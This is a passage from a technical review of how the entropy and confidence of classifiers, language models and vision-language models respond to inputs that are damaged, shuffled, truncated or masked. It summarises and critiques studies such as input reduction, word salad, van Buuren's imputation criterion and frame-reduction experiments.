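Larger models also tend to have lower uncertainty estimates. Ou and colleagues found this in both model families they tested. In Gamal Eldin's experiment, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a mean entropy of about 0.1 nats, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for the two smaller ones.

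A threshold chosen for one version of a model can therefore fail on the next. An entropy threshold of 0.4 would flag a typical failing program from base OpenCoder, which has an entropy of 0.475, but would miss one from the tuned version, which has an entropy of 0.240. Entropy on a damaged prompt is likewise best compared with the entropy of the same version of the same model on the intact prompt.

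## Early classifiers that stayed confident on meaningless text

Between 2018 and 2021, before chat systems, several research groups found that classifiers gave confident answers to damaged text. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of options instead of writing a reply. The options might be "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or the words of a passage at which an answer could start and end. Most of these studies report the probability of the chosen option and call it confidence. With two options, this probability determines the entropy exactly, and with three, the entropy can vary only slightly when the probability is close to 1.

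### Deleting words until the prediction changes

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, examined such models with a procedure they called input reduction. It starts from the model's prediction y on the full input x and scores each word by how much the probability of y would fall without it:

importance(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

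The procedure repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest score, rescoring the remaining words after each deletion, and stops when the next deletion would change the model's prediction. Computing exact scores takes one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues estimated them from the model's gradient, which takes a single pass. To find the shortest possible fragments, they also considered up to five candidate deletions at each step instead of only the lowest-scoring one.

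They applied this to three tasks, each with its own model. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. In SNLI, it reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They deleted words only from the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact.

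Input reduction cut the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still chose the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The average reduced input was 2.27 words long on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence on the reduced inputs was slightly lower than on the full ones for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the procedure with BERT, a newer pretrained model, and the average SQuAD question shrank from 11.54 tokens to 2.32.

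People did much worse with the fragments. On SQuAD, crowd workers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. On SNLI, it fell from 76.4% to 27.7% when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but only from 76.2% to 60.6% when it contradicted the premise, and hardly at all when it was neutral. Some workers may have avoided answering "follows from" when the hypothesis was a fragment. The models were right on every fragment, but only because Feng and colleagues had started from correct predictions and stopped deleting words before the predictions changed.

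A second SQuAD example is closer to damage that could happen by accident. The passage described where two football teams had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". The question no longer identified a team, so a coherent predictor would have divided its probability between the two practice grounds unless it had reason to expect one team. Instead, the model's confidence in the start of its answer rose from 0.90 to 0.92. It stayed above 0.90 as more words were removed, leaving "Where did practice Super?", and fell to 0.40 only when "Where" was removed too.

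Feng and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence. One possible cause is overfitting, since a classifier can keep improving its training score by making its distributions narrower. They tested for overfitting by running input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after each round of training. The earlier versions gave similar results, so stopping sooner would not have solved the problem.

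### Searched fragments and random ones

Input reduction finds a fragment that preserves the prediction, but it does not measure how common such fragments are. An eleven-word question contains 66 fragments of one or two words in their original order. If each had an independent 5% chance of preserving the prediction, an exhaustive search would find at least one for 97% of such questions. Each step of input reduction also favours the deletion that leaves the original prediction most probable, which biases the search towards high-confidence fragments. This bias makes it less surprising that BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of the SQuAD cases that Longpre and colleagues examined.

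Longpre and colleagues compared each reduced question with a random fragment of the same length, made by deleting words at random from the original. BERT's F1 score on SQuAD was 87.7 on the full questions, 87.7 on the reduced questions, which were chosen to preserve its answers, and 26.4 on the random fragments. Across six models, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on, random fragments scored between 18 and 46, against 68 to 88 for full questions. Losing most of a question at random therefore usually changed the answer. People given random fragments of SQuAD questions scored 26.5, almost the same as BERT.

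These scores do not measure entropy on the random fragments, and a model can switch to a different answer with equal confidence. The experiment shows that many two-word fragments fail to preserve a prediction, but not how often a randomly shortened question gets a confident answer.

Searched fragments are not arbitrary, either. When Longpre and colleagues trained pairs of models from different random starting points, the two models' fragments for the same question overlapped by 57% on average, compared with 14% for random fragments. Feng and colleagues had earlier found that on SNLI, fragments produced with one model triggered the same prediction in a model of a different design 81.3% of the time. Longpre and colleagues concluded that the fragments may carry useful signals that people cannot read, and that poor calibration does not explain them well. This is plausible for SQuAD, where the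 model still sees the paragraph and some facts in it are more likely than others to prompt a question. But it does not justify a confidence of 0.92 on the Broncos question, where the paragraph supports two answers.

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched instead for replacements that changed a question's meaning while the model gave the same answer with even higher probability. Such an attack is a good way to find weaknesses, but its success rate depends on how many alternatives it tries, so it is not an estimate of how often users would run into these weaknesses.

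### Word salad

Applying the same change to every input avoids this selection. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) defined nine "destructive transformations" intended to leave inputs with no correct label. Crowd workers judged 80% to 100% of the transformed sentences incomprehensible, depending on the transformation, compared with 8% of the originals.

They recorded agreement, the share of inputs on which the model makes the same prediction before and after the change, and confidence, the average probability of the predicted label. The table gives both, in percent, for RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) on MNLI (a dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied kinds of text).

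| Change to the hypothesis | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.3 |
| Sort the words alphabetically | 79.1 | 94.9 |
| Reverse their order | 76.9 | 94.2 |
| Shuffle them | 79.4 | 94.9 |
| Drop the least important half | 69.4 | 94.0 |
| Replace that half with random tokens | 63.0 | 94.8 |
| Replace that half with copies of an important token | 49.7 | 90.5 |
| Substitute the output of a crude translation system | 57.0 | 95.1 |
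| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The other two transformations copied material from the premise into the hypothesis, and the model usually predicted that the hypothesis followed. Average confidence over all the damaged MNLI inputs was 94.6%. With three labels, the average entropy was therefore at most 0.25 nats, out of a possible 1.10. Gupta and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions using entropy as using confidence. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be paraphrases, confidence fell only from 98.9% to 98.8%.

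When the translation system supplied the hypothesis, RoBERTa changed its prediction 43% of the time but was as confident as it was on shuffled text, so its confidence was not merely carried over from the original sentence.

Dropping the least important half of the words uses the model's own gradients to choose them, much as input reduction does, so 69.4% probably overstates the agreement that random deletion would produce. Sorting, reversing and shuffling don't use gradients and gave higher agreement, but they keep every word. Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on shuffled film reviews, and it classified normal reviews with 92.0% accuracy, against 94.0% for a model trained on normal text. Most of what a classifier needs for this task evidently survives shuffling. In that sense, shuffling is closer to garbling that the model can repair than to removal, although people shown transformed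 inputs were right only 49% of the time on reviews and 35% on MNLI.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI pair a hundred times, leaving no word in its original position. RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffle for 98.7% of the pairs, but a model guessing at random among three labels would reach practically 100%. The average share of shuffles that received the correct label is more informative, and it was 70.7% for pairs the model had originally classified correctly. Sinha and colleagues plotted entropy only for the shuffles that received the correct label, and it was low on those.

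### Substituted words in a passage

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, damaged the passage instead of the question. They replaced 25% of its characters with lookalike symbols, replaced 25% of its words with near neighbours from a table of word similarities, or paraphrased its sentences, but left the words of the answer intact. Replacing words turned "Microscopic conservative forces", for instance, into "insects conservative troops".

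Their models output one distribution for where the answer starts, s, and one for where it ends, e. Wu and colleagues calculated confidence as

confidence = 1 − (Hₙ(s) + Hₙ(e)) / 2

Hₙ is normalised entropy, meaning entropy divided by its maximum, log n for a passage of n words. Confidence is 0 when all positions are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of both positions.

For models trained on clean text, lookalike characters caused the most errors and the most uncertainty, so entropy gave some warning. Word substitutions caused the most high-confidence errors only in models that had also trained on damaged passages, where the correct answer was still the target for every damaged passage. Confidence in wrong answers was highest in the models trained on the largest number of damaged passages. On character damage, BERT's confidence in its wrong answers ranged from 0 to 1 after training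 on clean or half-damaged data, but was above 0.8 when all the training passages had been damaged or when damaged copies were added to clean ones.

Two details limit the comparison. The word substitutions preserved the meaning in 65% of a sample of 100 passages, so many of the altered passages were awkward but still informative. Wu and colleagues also had only the top start and end probabilities for BERT, so they spread the remaining probability evenly over the other words, which gives the highest possible entropy. For example, if BERT puts 0.5 on one position in a 137-word passage, about the SQuAD average, its confidence is 0.36 when the rest is spread evenly and 0.86 when the rest is all on one other word. This approximation may partly explain their finding that BERT was less confident in its errors than an older model.

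### Training for high entropy on damaged text

Feng and colleagues proposed a direct remedy. They ran input reduction on the training data and then trained each model further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct predictions on normal inputs x. The second, weighted by λ, rewards high entropy on the reduced inputs x̃. Accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one percentage point on every task. Input reduction now stopped earlier, at 4.97 words instead of 2.27 on SQuAD, 2.20 instead of 1.50 on SNLI and 2.87 instead of 2.30 on VQA. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's scores on the new fragments rose from 31.7 to 51.6 on SQuAD and also improved on VQA, but changed little on SNLI.

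Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not lengthen the fragments or improve accuracy, possibly because the models were already less certain on random fragments. That would fit the low scores that Longpre and colleagues found on such fragments. They also found that a similar entropy penalty lowered F1 by only 0.2 points on the kind of data a model was trained on, but by 2.7 points on average across other question-answering data. If the fragments do carry signals that transfer to other data, the penalty may teach the model to ignore some of them.

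Standard calibration methods did not help. Gupta and colleagues tried three on MNLI, and the best reduced the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.05, but agreement on reordered text fell only from 82.4% to 80.4%. These methods correct confidence on normal inputs but do not detect abnormal ones.

They then compared three ways to reject damaged inputs: a probability threshold on the original model, a probability threshold on the model after entropy training, and an extra "invalid" label that the model learned from damaged examples. The table gives the percentage of damaged inputs that each method caught. MRPC is a second paraphrase dataset, and SST-2 contains film reviews.

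| Data set | Threshold, original model | Threshold after entropy training | "Invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 58.0 | 89.2 | 97.1 |
| SNLI | 54.7 | 93.5 | 98.4 |
| QQP | 29.2 | 88.7 | 95.2 |
| MRPC | 36.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SST-2 | 35.8 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

The first column is a fair measure of how well the untreated confidence signal detected damage. It caught some, but lowered accuracy on normal text by up to about four percentage points. The other two columns come from models trained on all nine transformations. When Gupta and colleagues trained the "invalid" label on shuffled text alone, the model caught 99.6% of sorted inputs but only 33% of inputs with the least important half dropped. A model trained on sorted copies of the premise caught fewer than 1% of the inputs with half dropped. So training on damaged text works well for damage that resembles the training examples but can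 fail badly on other kinds.

Sinha and colleagues obtained a similar result by training models to have high entropy on sentences with shuffled words. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal text. A model that gave every shuffle the same label would score about a third.

### Models that can decline

A classifier given meaningless text has to choose a label even though none applies, but it does not have to be confident in that label. With three labels, it could give each a probability of one third. Training did little to encourage this, since every example was well formed and had a correct label.

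Generative models also tolerate missing text, at least when a search chooses what to delete. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that greedy deletion removed an average of 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the continuation. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a search removed 65% of the characters from prompts with worked examples, across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, while preserving the content of the output. The largest models tolerated the most deletion. Much of the deleted text may have been harmless redundancy, because a model that can already do a task needs few examples of it. Neither result shows how deletion affected the entropy of the output.

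It is less clear whether language models share the classifiers' insensitivity to word order. *Evil twins are not that evil* shuffled prompts after pruning them, and the resulting continuations had almost no overlap with the originals, scoring 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a whole continuation is much easier to change than a choice among three labels, and pruning had already removed the redundant words.

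In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to word salad. Asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a model still answered "France", as it would to "Where is Paris located?" Models did not usually answer this way. OLMo-2 models that the researchers trained on sentences with fixed grammatical patterns had an accuracy of at least 0.90 when antonyms reversed the meaning, but at most 0.28 when random words filled the same pattern. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.83 with random words on one sentiment task, but this is hard to interpret because it scored only 0.33 when synonyms preserved the meaning. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model was confident or whether "France" was only its best guess from the word "Paris".

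The largest difference is that a generative model can reply that a question makes no sense or request the missing content, such as which team the user means in the question about practice grounds. A confident abstention has low entropy, so high entropy is no longer the right target. For teaching generative models to abstain, the "invalid" label is a closer precedent than entropy training because it gives the model a correct output to produce with high confidence.

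## Passages and videos with part of the evidence removed

The early reading-comprehension experiments deleted words from the question and left the passage whole. More recent ones keep the question intact and remove part of the passage, video or image that holds the answer. Similar gaps occur in practice when a search system retrieves half a document or a camera drops frames. Entropy usually rises when the missing part mattered. For some questions, though, models give the same wrong answer every time once the evidence is gone, and in one video experiment entropy barely changed.

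### Truncated passages

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested gpt-4o-mini on 400 SQuAD passages, with one question each. The prompt included none of the passage, the first 10%, 30% or 50% of its characters, or the full text. At each of these five levels, the model answered every question ten times, in one to three words, at a temperature of 0.7.

Van Buuren computed answer entropy for each set of ten answers, along with the share of the most common answer, which van Buuren calls confidence. Both measures count differently worded answers as different unless light text clean-up makes them identical.

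Average answer entropy rose steadily as more text was removed and accuracy fell. The share of the most common answer also fell, but more slowly. The contrast was greatest in a subset of 148 "context-sensitive" questions. Without the passage, the model's accuracy on these was 0.05, but its most common answer had an average share of 0.52, which is about ten times too high if read as a probability of being right.

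However, the share is a better warning sign than this comparison suggests. The subset contains only questions on which all ten answers agreed when the model had the full passage, so the share fell from 1.00 to 0.52, a drop that anyone who knew the usual value would notice. Entropy has the advantage of also reflecting how the remaining answers are spread. If five of the ten samples agree, the share is 0.5 whatever the others are, but the entropy is 0.69 nats if the other five agree on a second answer and 1.50 nats if they all differ.

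In van Buuren's data, this advantage is small. With half of each passage left, entropy explained 24.3% of the variance in accuracy across all 400 questions, and the share of the most common answer explained 18.6%. With a tenth left, the figures were 24.9% and 21.2%. Neither signal explained more than a quarter of the variance, and van Buuren gives no margin of error for the gap between them.

### The multiple-imputation criterion

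Van Buuren is a statistician who works on missing data, and the experiment's standard comes from that field. Donald Rubin set out one of the field's methods, multiple imputation, in 1987. An analyst fills each gap in a data set several times with different plausible values, analyses each completed version and pools the results. The spread between the results measures the uncertainty due to the missing data.

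Filling each gap once with the best guess removes that spread. Suppose a survey lacks the body mass index of a hundred people, and their other answers suggest an average of 27. Obesity starts at 30, so entering 27 for everyone implies that none of them is obese, but a realistic spread around 27 would put some of them above 30. Statisticians call a method improper if it understates uncertainty in this way.

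Van Buuren treats each sampled answer as the result of one implicit completion of the missing text. The variance between imputations, the usual measure of spread, can't be calculated for answers in words, so Van Buuren uses the entropy of the answers instead. For a proper imputer, this entropy should rise as more information goes missing. Multiple imputation also counts the uncertainty within each completed data set. Van Buuren names the token probabilities of a single answer as the natural counterpart to that uncertainty, but does not use them in the experiment.

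To express how much a passage helps, van Buuren defines the resolution ratio

ρ = (H₀ − H) / H₀

where H₀ is the answer entropy without any passage and H the entropy with whatever text the model receives. Negative values count as 0. If entropy is 1.33 nats without the passage and 0.33 with half of it, the half has resolved 75% of the uncertainty. Estimating the ratio takes two sets of samples and no correct answers, so a user could calculate it for a live system. On the full sample, complete passages had a ratio of 0.81.

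However, the ratio measures agreement, not accuracy, so a false passage that led all ten samples to the same wrong answer would score 1. To avoid dividing by zero, Van Buuren also sets the ratio to 0 whenever H₀ is 0, which hides some of the most important passages.

### Memorised, biased and uncertain answers

Van Buuren sorted the 400 questions by how the model behaved with the full passage and without any of it.

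| Group | With the full passage | Without the passage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Always right | Always right, entropy near 0 | 54 |
| Biased | Always right | Always wrong, entropy near 0 | 41 |
| Uncertain | Always right | Entropy above 0 | 175 |
| Other | Everything else | Everything else | 130 |

These definitions leave little for the last group except questions that the model did not answer correctly every time even with the full passage.

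The three named groups come to 270 questions. For the 175 uncertain ones, entropy gave the warning that van Buuren's criterion requires. The 54 memorised ones needed no warning, because the model had learned the answers in training and did not need the missing evidence. These memorised questions also show a limit of the criterion, because entropy should rise with the information this particular model lacks, not with the amount of missing text.

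The 41 biased questions are dangerous because, without the passage, the model was always wrong on them and almost always gave the same answer. A system that accepted only answers with near-zero entropy would answer 95 of the 270 questions without the passage, and 41 of those answers (43%) would be wrong. The filter would still be useful, since 95% of the answers in the high-entropy subset were wrong. Comparing entropy with and without the passage would not expose the 41 errors either, because both values are close to zero.

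One biased question was "What does AFC stand for?" With the passage, which was about Super Bowl 50, the American football final, the model always answered "American Football Conference". Without it, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation", a real organisation and a sensible answer to the question alone. The model did know about American football, since it named the Denver Broncos every time it was asked, without the passage, which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50. But the original question didn't indicate which AFC the user meant, so the model filled in one meaning and answered with certainty, as the argument about filling in predicts for a model with one strong guess.

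Van Buuren's table gives this question an entropy of 0 without the passage, but of the six samples printed beside it, five read "Asian Football Confederation" and one reads "Asian Football Conference". Those six alone would give 0.45 nats, and one different answer among ten would give 0.33. The clean-up may have merged the two names, or the printed samples may not be the ones used to calculate the figure. The zero may not be exact, but the example still holds because both wordings are wrong and a user would read them as the same mistake.

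The resolution ratio fails on this question. The passage raised accuracy from 0 to 1, but the ratio is 0 because there was no entropy to resolve. The ratio is also 0 for the memorised question about the Broncos, where the passage changed nothing. If all 95 memorised and biased questions score 0, the average over 400 questions cannot exceed 0.76, so the reported 0.81 was presumably calculated without such questions or by comparing average entropies.

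An uncertain question from the same passage asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50, which was "Golden anniversary". The printed answers without the passage are "Celebration of Champions" twice and "Celebration of greatness", "Legacy Game" and "Broncos vs. Panthers" once each. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is

−(0.4 log 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.37 + 0.97 = 1.33 nats

which agrees with van Buuren's figure. The same answers show how the choice of signal matters. Three of the five begin with "Celebration", so entropy over the first word alone would be only 0.95 nats.

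Van Buuren suggests that softmax, the function that converts a model's scores into probabilities, may cause biased answers because it concentrates probability on the most likely answer. This is doubtful, because softmax gives equal scores equal probabilities, so the scores must already favour one answer. In the AFC example, a simpler explanation is that one meaning of the abbreviation is more common in the training text than the other.

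### Limits of the truncation experiment

The context-sensitive subset is not independent evidence that entropy rises when the passage is removed, because its questions were selected for that rise. A question qualified only if its entropy was at most 0.05 nats with the passage and at least 0.5 without it, and if removing the passage lowered accuracy by at least 0.6. With ten samples, the smallest entropy above zero is 0.33 nats, so all ten answers had to be the same with the passage, and at most eight could be the same without it. These criteria also excluded every biased question. Van Buuren acknowledges that the selection partly produces the favourable pattern. The full sample, which was not selected this way, shows the same trend more weakly.

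The percentages of text are also a poor guide to how much relevant information was missing. Truncation keeps the start of the passage, where SQuAD answers tend to be. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found this pattern in version 2 of the dataset, with a long tail of answers further on. In version 1.1, *Single-Sentence Reader* (2023) counted 27,929 training questions with the answer in the first sentence. One passage cut to 30% of its length may therefore keep all the relevant information, while another loses all of it. Comparing the full passage with no passage is cleaner, because removing the whole passage removes any evidence it contained.

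The model may also have been less certain on some of the 41 biased questions than its identical answers suggest, because lowering the temperature to 0.7 sharpens the distribution. If the wrong answer depends on one token with a probability of 0.8, and a single alternative has the remaining 0.2, the lower temperature raises 0.8 to 0.88. The chance of ten identical wrong answers then rises from 11% to 27%. The definitions also include abstentions, so a model that replied "Not specified" ten times would count as always wrong with zero entropy. The same problem arises with unanswerable maths and clinical questions.

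These results all concern answer entropy on one small OpenAI model. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) provides some support from Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' uncertainty fell when adding a correct passage turned a wrong answer into a right one. This finding covers only cases where the passage helped, so it does not show how often uncertainty changes when the passage fails to help.

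### A theory of informative prompts

Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect van Buuren's trend. They describe answering as three steps. The model first matches the prompt to a prompt concept, Zₓ, the complete task or subject that the prompt partly describes. It then maps Zₓ to a response concept, Z_y, the content the answer should have. Finally, it puts that content into words, Y.

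A prompt may mention only some of a concept's attributes. "An English mathematician who broke codes" fits Alan Turing but also several of his colleagues. Adding that he introduced the Turing machine leaves only Turing. An underspecified prompt fits several concepts, and the model's answers vary because they are about different ones.

The theory assumes that the model has learned all three mappings perfectly. On that assumption, Zhang, Verma and colleagues argue that the entropy of the prompt concept strictly decreases as the prompt becomes more informative and reaches zero when the prompt specifies the concept completely. For a prompt X, they connect this to the answer through the inequality

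H(Z_y | X) ≤ H(Zₓ | X) + H(Z_y | Zₓ)

The first term on the right is uncertainty about what the prompt means. The second is randomness in the step from the task to the content of the answer, which disappears if the model always takes that step the same way. Once the prompt is complete, the entropy of the final wording settles at

H(Y | Z_y) + ε, where ε ≤ H(Z_y | Zₓ)

The first term here covers different wordings of the same content, and ε covers the model's own inconsistency.

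Zhang, Verma and colleagues conclude that the entropy of the response concept also strictly decreases with every gain in information, but their proof shows only that an upper limit on that entropy falls. The entropy itself can stay the same. For example, if every realistic train speed gives the same answer, the entropy is already zero and learning the speed cannot reduce it. The proof also treats an inequality that holds on average over prompts as if it held for each prompt, but new information can raise the entropy for an individual prompt.

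The theory is therefore best read as a statement about averages for an ideal model. Read this way, it agrees with the general result that removing information cannot lower a coherent predictor's entropy on average, and it does not rule out the AFC case. Zhang, Verma and colleagues themselves warn that a model with a wrong mapping from task to answer can give poor answers with low uncertainty, and that a model can be "blindly confident" when it is wrong.

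The experiments by Zhang, Verma and colleagues are more persuasive than their proof. They took multiple-choice questions from a medical dataset and from ARC, a set of school science questions, and replaced a growing share of randomly chosen tokens with spaces. Removed tokens were never restored, so each version contained strictly less text than the one before. They drew 100 answers to every version of a question at a temperature of 1 and repeated the procedure with five random choices of tokens. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and answer entropy rose for three open models and three commercial ones. Entropy rose at every step for the larger models, but not always for the smaller ones. The researchers single out Qwen2-1.5B as deviating from the predicted behaviour.

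The same pattern appeared when they removed sentences from passages in RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams. This damage is closer to van Buuren's truncation, and here the model chose from a fixed list of options. In a smaller test on ten RACE questions, they deleted one sentence at a time. For some questions, deleting the same sentences lowered accuracy and raised entropy in different models, which suggests that the content of the missing sentence mattered more than its length.

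Entropy can also rise when nothing is missing from the prompt. Adding irrelevant sentences from SQuAD to a complete prompt also made the responses more varied. A high value can therefore mean that the prompt contains too little relevant text or too much irrelevant text.

### Fewer frames from the same video

An experiment on video questions seems to contradict these results. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 300 questions from NExT-QA. This dataset has five-option questions about short clips of everyday activity. The questions were split equally among causes, the order of events and descriptions.

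In the full condition the model received 15 to 18 frames from each clip, 12 of them evenly spaced and the rest from the middle third. In the reduced condition it received six evenly spaced frames. Two further conditions also used six frames, taken from the first half of the clip in one and the second half in the other.

Ortiz measured confidence with two separate prompts. In one, he asked the model for an answer and a number between 0 and 1, which is its stated confidence. In the other, he asked for a single letter, rescaled the token probabilities of A to E to add up to one, and computed the highest probability and the entropy. He divided the entropy by its maximum, log 5, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

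Cutting the number of frames by two thirds, from 18 to six, lowered the share of questions with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 only from 64% to 55%. The share with a top token probability of at least 0.9 rose from 61% to 63%, and mean entropy fell slightly. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it has too little evidence, and that the fault lies in its internal representations, because the token probabilities changed even less than the stated confidence.

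The accuracy figures suggest a different reading. The table gives the averages for all four conditions.

| Frames | Accuracy, number prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy, letter prompt | Top probability | Entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18, whole clip | 76.4% | 0.818 | 82.4% | 0.871 | 0.298 |
| 6, whole clip | 72.6% | 0.786 | 81.3% | 0.876 | 0.282 |
| 6, first half | 74.3% | 0.792 | 77.3% | 0.861 | 0.319 |
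| 6, second half | 74.7% | 0.800 | 78.7% | 0.872 | 0.302 |

With six frames from the whole clip, accuracy on the letter prompt fell by 1.1 percentage points, about three questions in 300. The model could still answer almost as well without most of the frames, so there was little reason for its probabilities to spread out. Ortiz compares the results with a line on which confidence falls in proportion to the number of frames. A model on that line would have an average top probability of about 0.29 while getting 81% of its answers right.

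Stated confidence followed accuracy closely. It fell by 3.2 points when accuracy fell by 3.8, and the changes in the two half-clip conditions also matched to within a point. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71, the error rate was nearly the same with the full set of frames (9.4%) as with six (9.3%). With six frames, the system answered 53.7% of the questions at this threshold instead of 63.7%, as intended when there is less evidence.

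Even Ortiz's main example of overconfidence fits this reading. The model was asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With 18 frames, it correctly answered that the brown dog used its paws, with a confidence of 1.00. With six frames, it chose a wrong option with a confidence of 0.70. That is high for a wrong answer but still a large drop, and the answer would have been withheld under the 0.71 threshold.

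The half-clip conditions on the letter prompt are better evidence for Ortiz's conclusion. When the model saw frames from only the first half, accuracy fell by 5.1 points and the top probability by 1.0. With only the second half, accuracy fell by 3.7 points and the top probability did not fall at all. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to almost 9, so the top probability does seem to respond too little to the missing evidence. However, the differences are small, and on the number prompt the model did slightly better with either half than with six frames from the whole clip. With 300 questions, some of this variation is likely to be noise.

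At the same threshold, the model answered 81 of 100 descriptive questions in both conditions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 92.6% to 86.4%. This may be another weakness, but five more errors are too few to establish a pattern.

### How much the missing frames contained

Ortiz acknowledges that removing frames is not the same as removing relevant information. In NExT-GQA, a version of the NExT-QA dataset, people marked the segment of the clip that supports each answer. According to *DiffGround* (2026), these segments average 6.7 seconds and the clips 39.5 seconds. Six frames spaced evenly across a clip of average length are about 6.6 seconds apart, so a segment of average length would nearly always contain one of them. A three-second segment would contain none of them about half the time.

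Cutting half of a clip removes more of the evidence. *Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (2025) reports that the marked segments are spread evenly over the clips. If a seven-second segment can start anywhere in a 40-second clip, cutting a given half removes the whole segment about 39% of the time. Yet accuracy on the letter prompt fell by no more than about five points. A third of Ortiz's sample consisted of descriptive questions, which NExT-GQA leaves out because their answers are often visible almost throughout the clip. But that alone cannot explain why so many answers stayed correct.

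The answer options probably helped the model. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) explains that the wrong options in NExT-QA were chosen from a pool of candidate answers by textual similarity, and that a reader can sometimes find the right one without watching the video. It adds that models released after 2021 may have seen the dataset in training. In *Perceive, Query & Reason* (2024), a model did reasonably well with one randomly chosen frame. Still, *Redundancy-aware Transformer for Video Question Answering* (2023) found that when few frames were selected, changing their number could change accuracy on the dataset by about five points. Ortiz did not test the model without frames, which would have measured how much it could answer from the question and options alone.

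That missing condition is probably the largest difference between the two experiments. Van Buuren removed the whole passage, and accuracy fell to 0.05 in the context-sensitive subset. Ortiz kept a third of the frames, and accuracy stayed above 72% in every condition. We therefore cannot expect entropy to rise equally in both.

The signals also differ. Van Buuren sampled free-form answers, while Ortiz looked at one token and rescaled the probabilities of five letters. Rescaling discards any probability the model assigned to a refusal, and the letter prompt did not offer abstention as a choice. Having only five options also prevents entropy from exceeding log 5. But multiple choice cannot be the whole explanation, since the medical and science questions in the experiments by Zhang, Verma and colleagues also had fixed options, and entropy rose there as information was removed. The models were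 also different, and no study has yet run both tests on the same model.

### Masking the part of an image that matters

If redundancy explains the flat result, removing the evidence a question depends on should raise entropy, and removing other content should not. Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, tested this on still images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The 176 questions were mostly about an object's colour, material, shape or identity. A grey rectangle grew over the object in four steps until it covered the object's bounding box.

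With the object fully covered, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, and mean token entropy rose from 0.826 to 1.382. For 170 of the questions, Muhamath also covered a less relevant part of the image with a rectangle of the same size. Accuracy then fell by only 0.6 percentage points, and entropy hardly changed. This supports redundancy as an explanation for Ortiz's result. It also shows that token entropy, not only answer entropy, can respond to missing visual evidence.

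Confidence changes less regularly within individual questions than the average suggests. Muhamath found that token confidence rose in 43.6% of the steps, although each step removed more of the evidence. A single small loss of evidence is therefore barely more likely to lower confidence than to raise it. Confidence rose at least once for 92% of the questions, but this figure is less useful and sounds worse than it is, because a signal that moved up or down at random would rise at least once in four steps 94% of the time. Entropy can thus be used to detect substantial damage across many questions and still be unreliable for detecting a little more damage to one of them.

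Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, found even less response to a milder change. Across six vision-language models, blurring the region relevant to the question left the next-token distribution almost the same on 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. Zhang argues that the blur was strong enough to matter, because a simple classifier trained on the models' image encoders could tell blurred images from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. But a classifier can detect blur that leaves the answer visible. A blurred bicycle is still recognisable as a bicycle, so the blur should not change a model's answer about whether one is present. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one of the models, only 6% of samples were similarly unaffected.

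In six of Zhang's examples, three models gave wrong answers with a probability above 0.99, and blurring the relevant region barely changed the distribution. The models already made these errors on the clear images, so blurring did not cause them, but the models' confidence did not depend on the part of the image that should have justified it.

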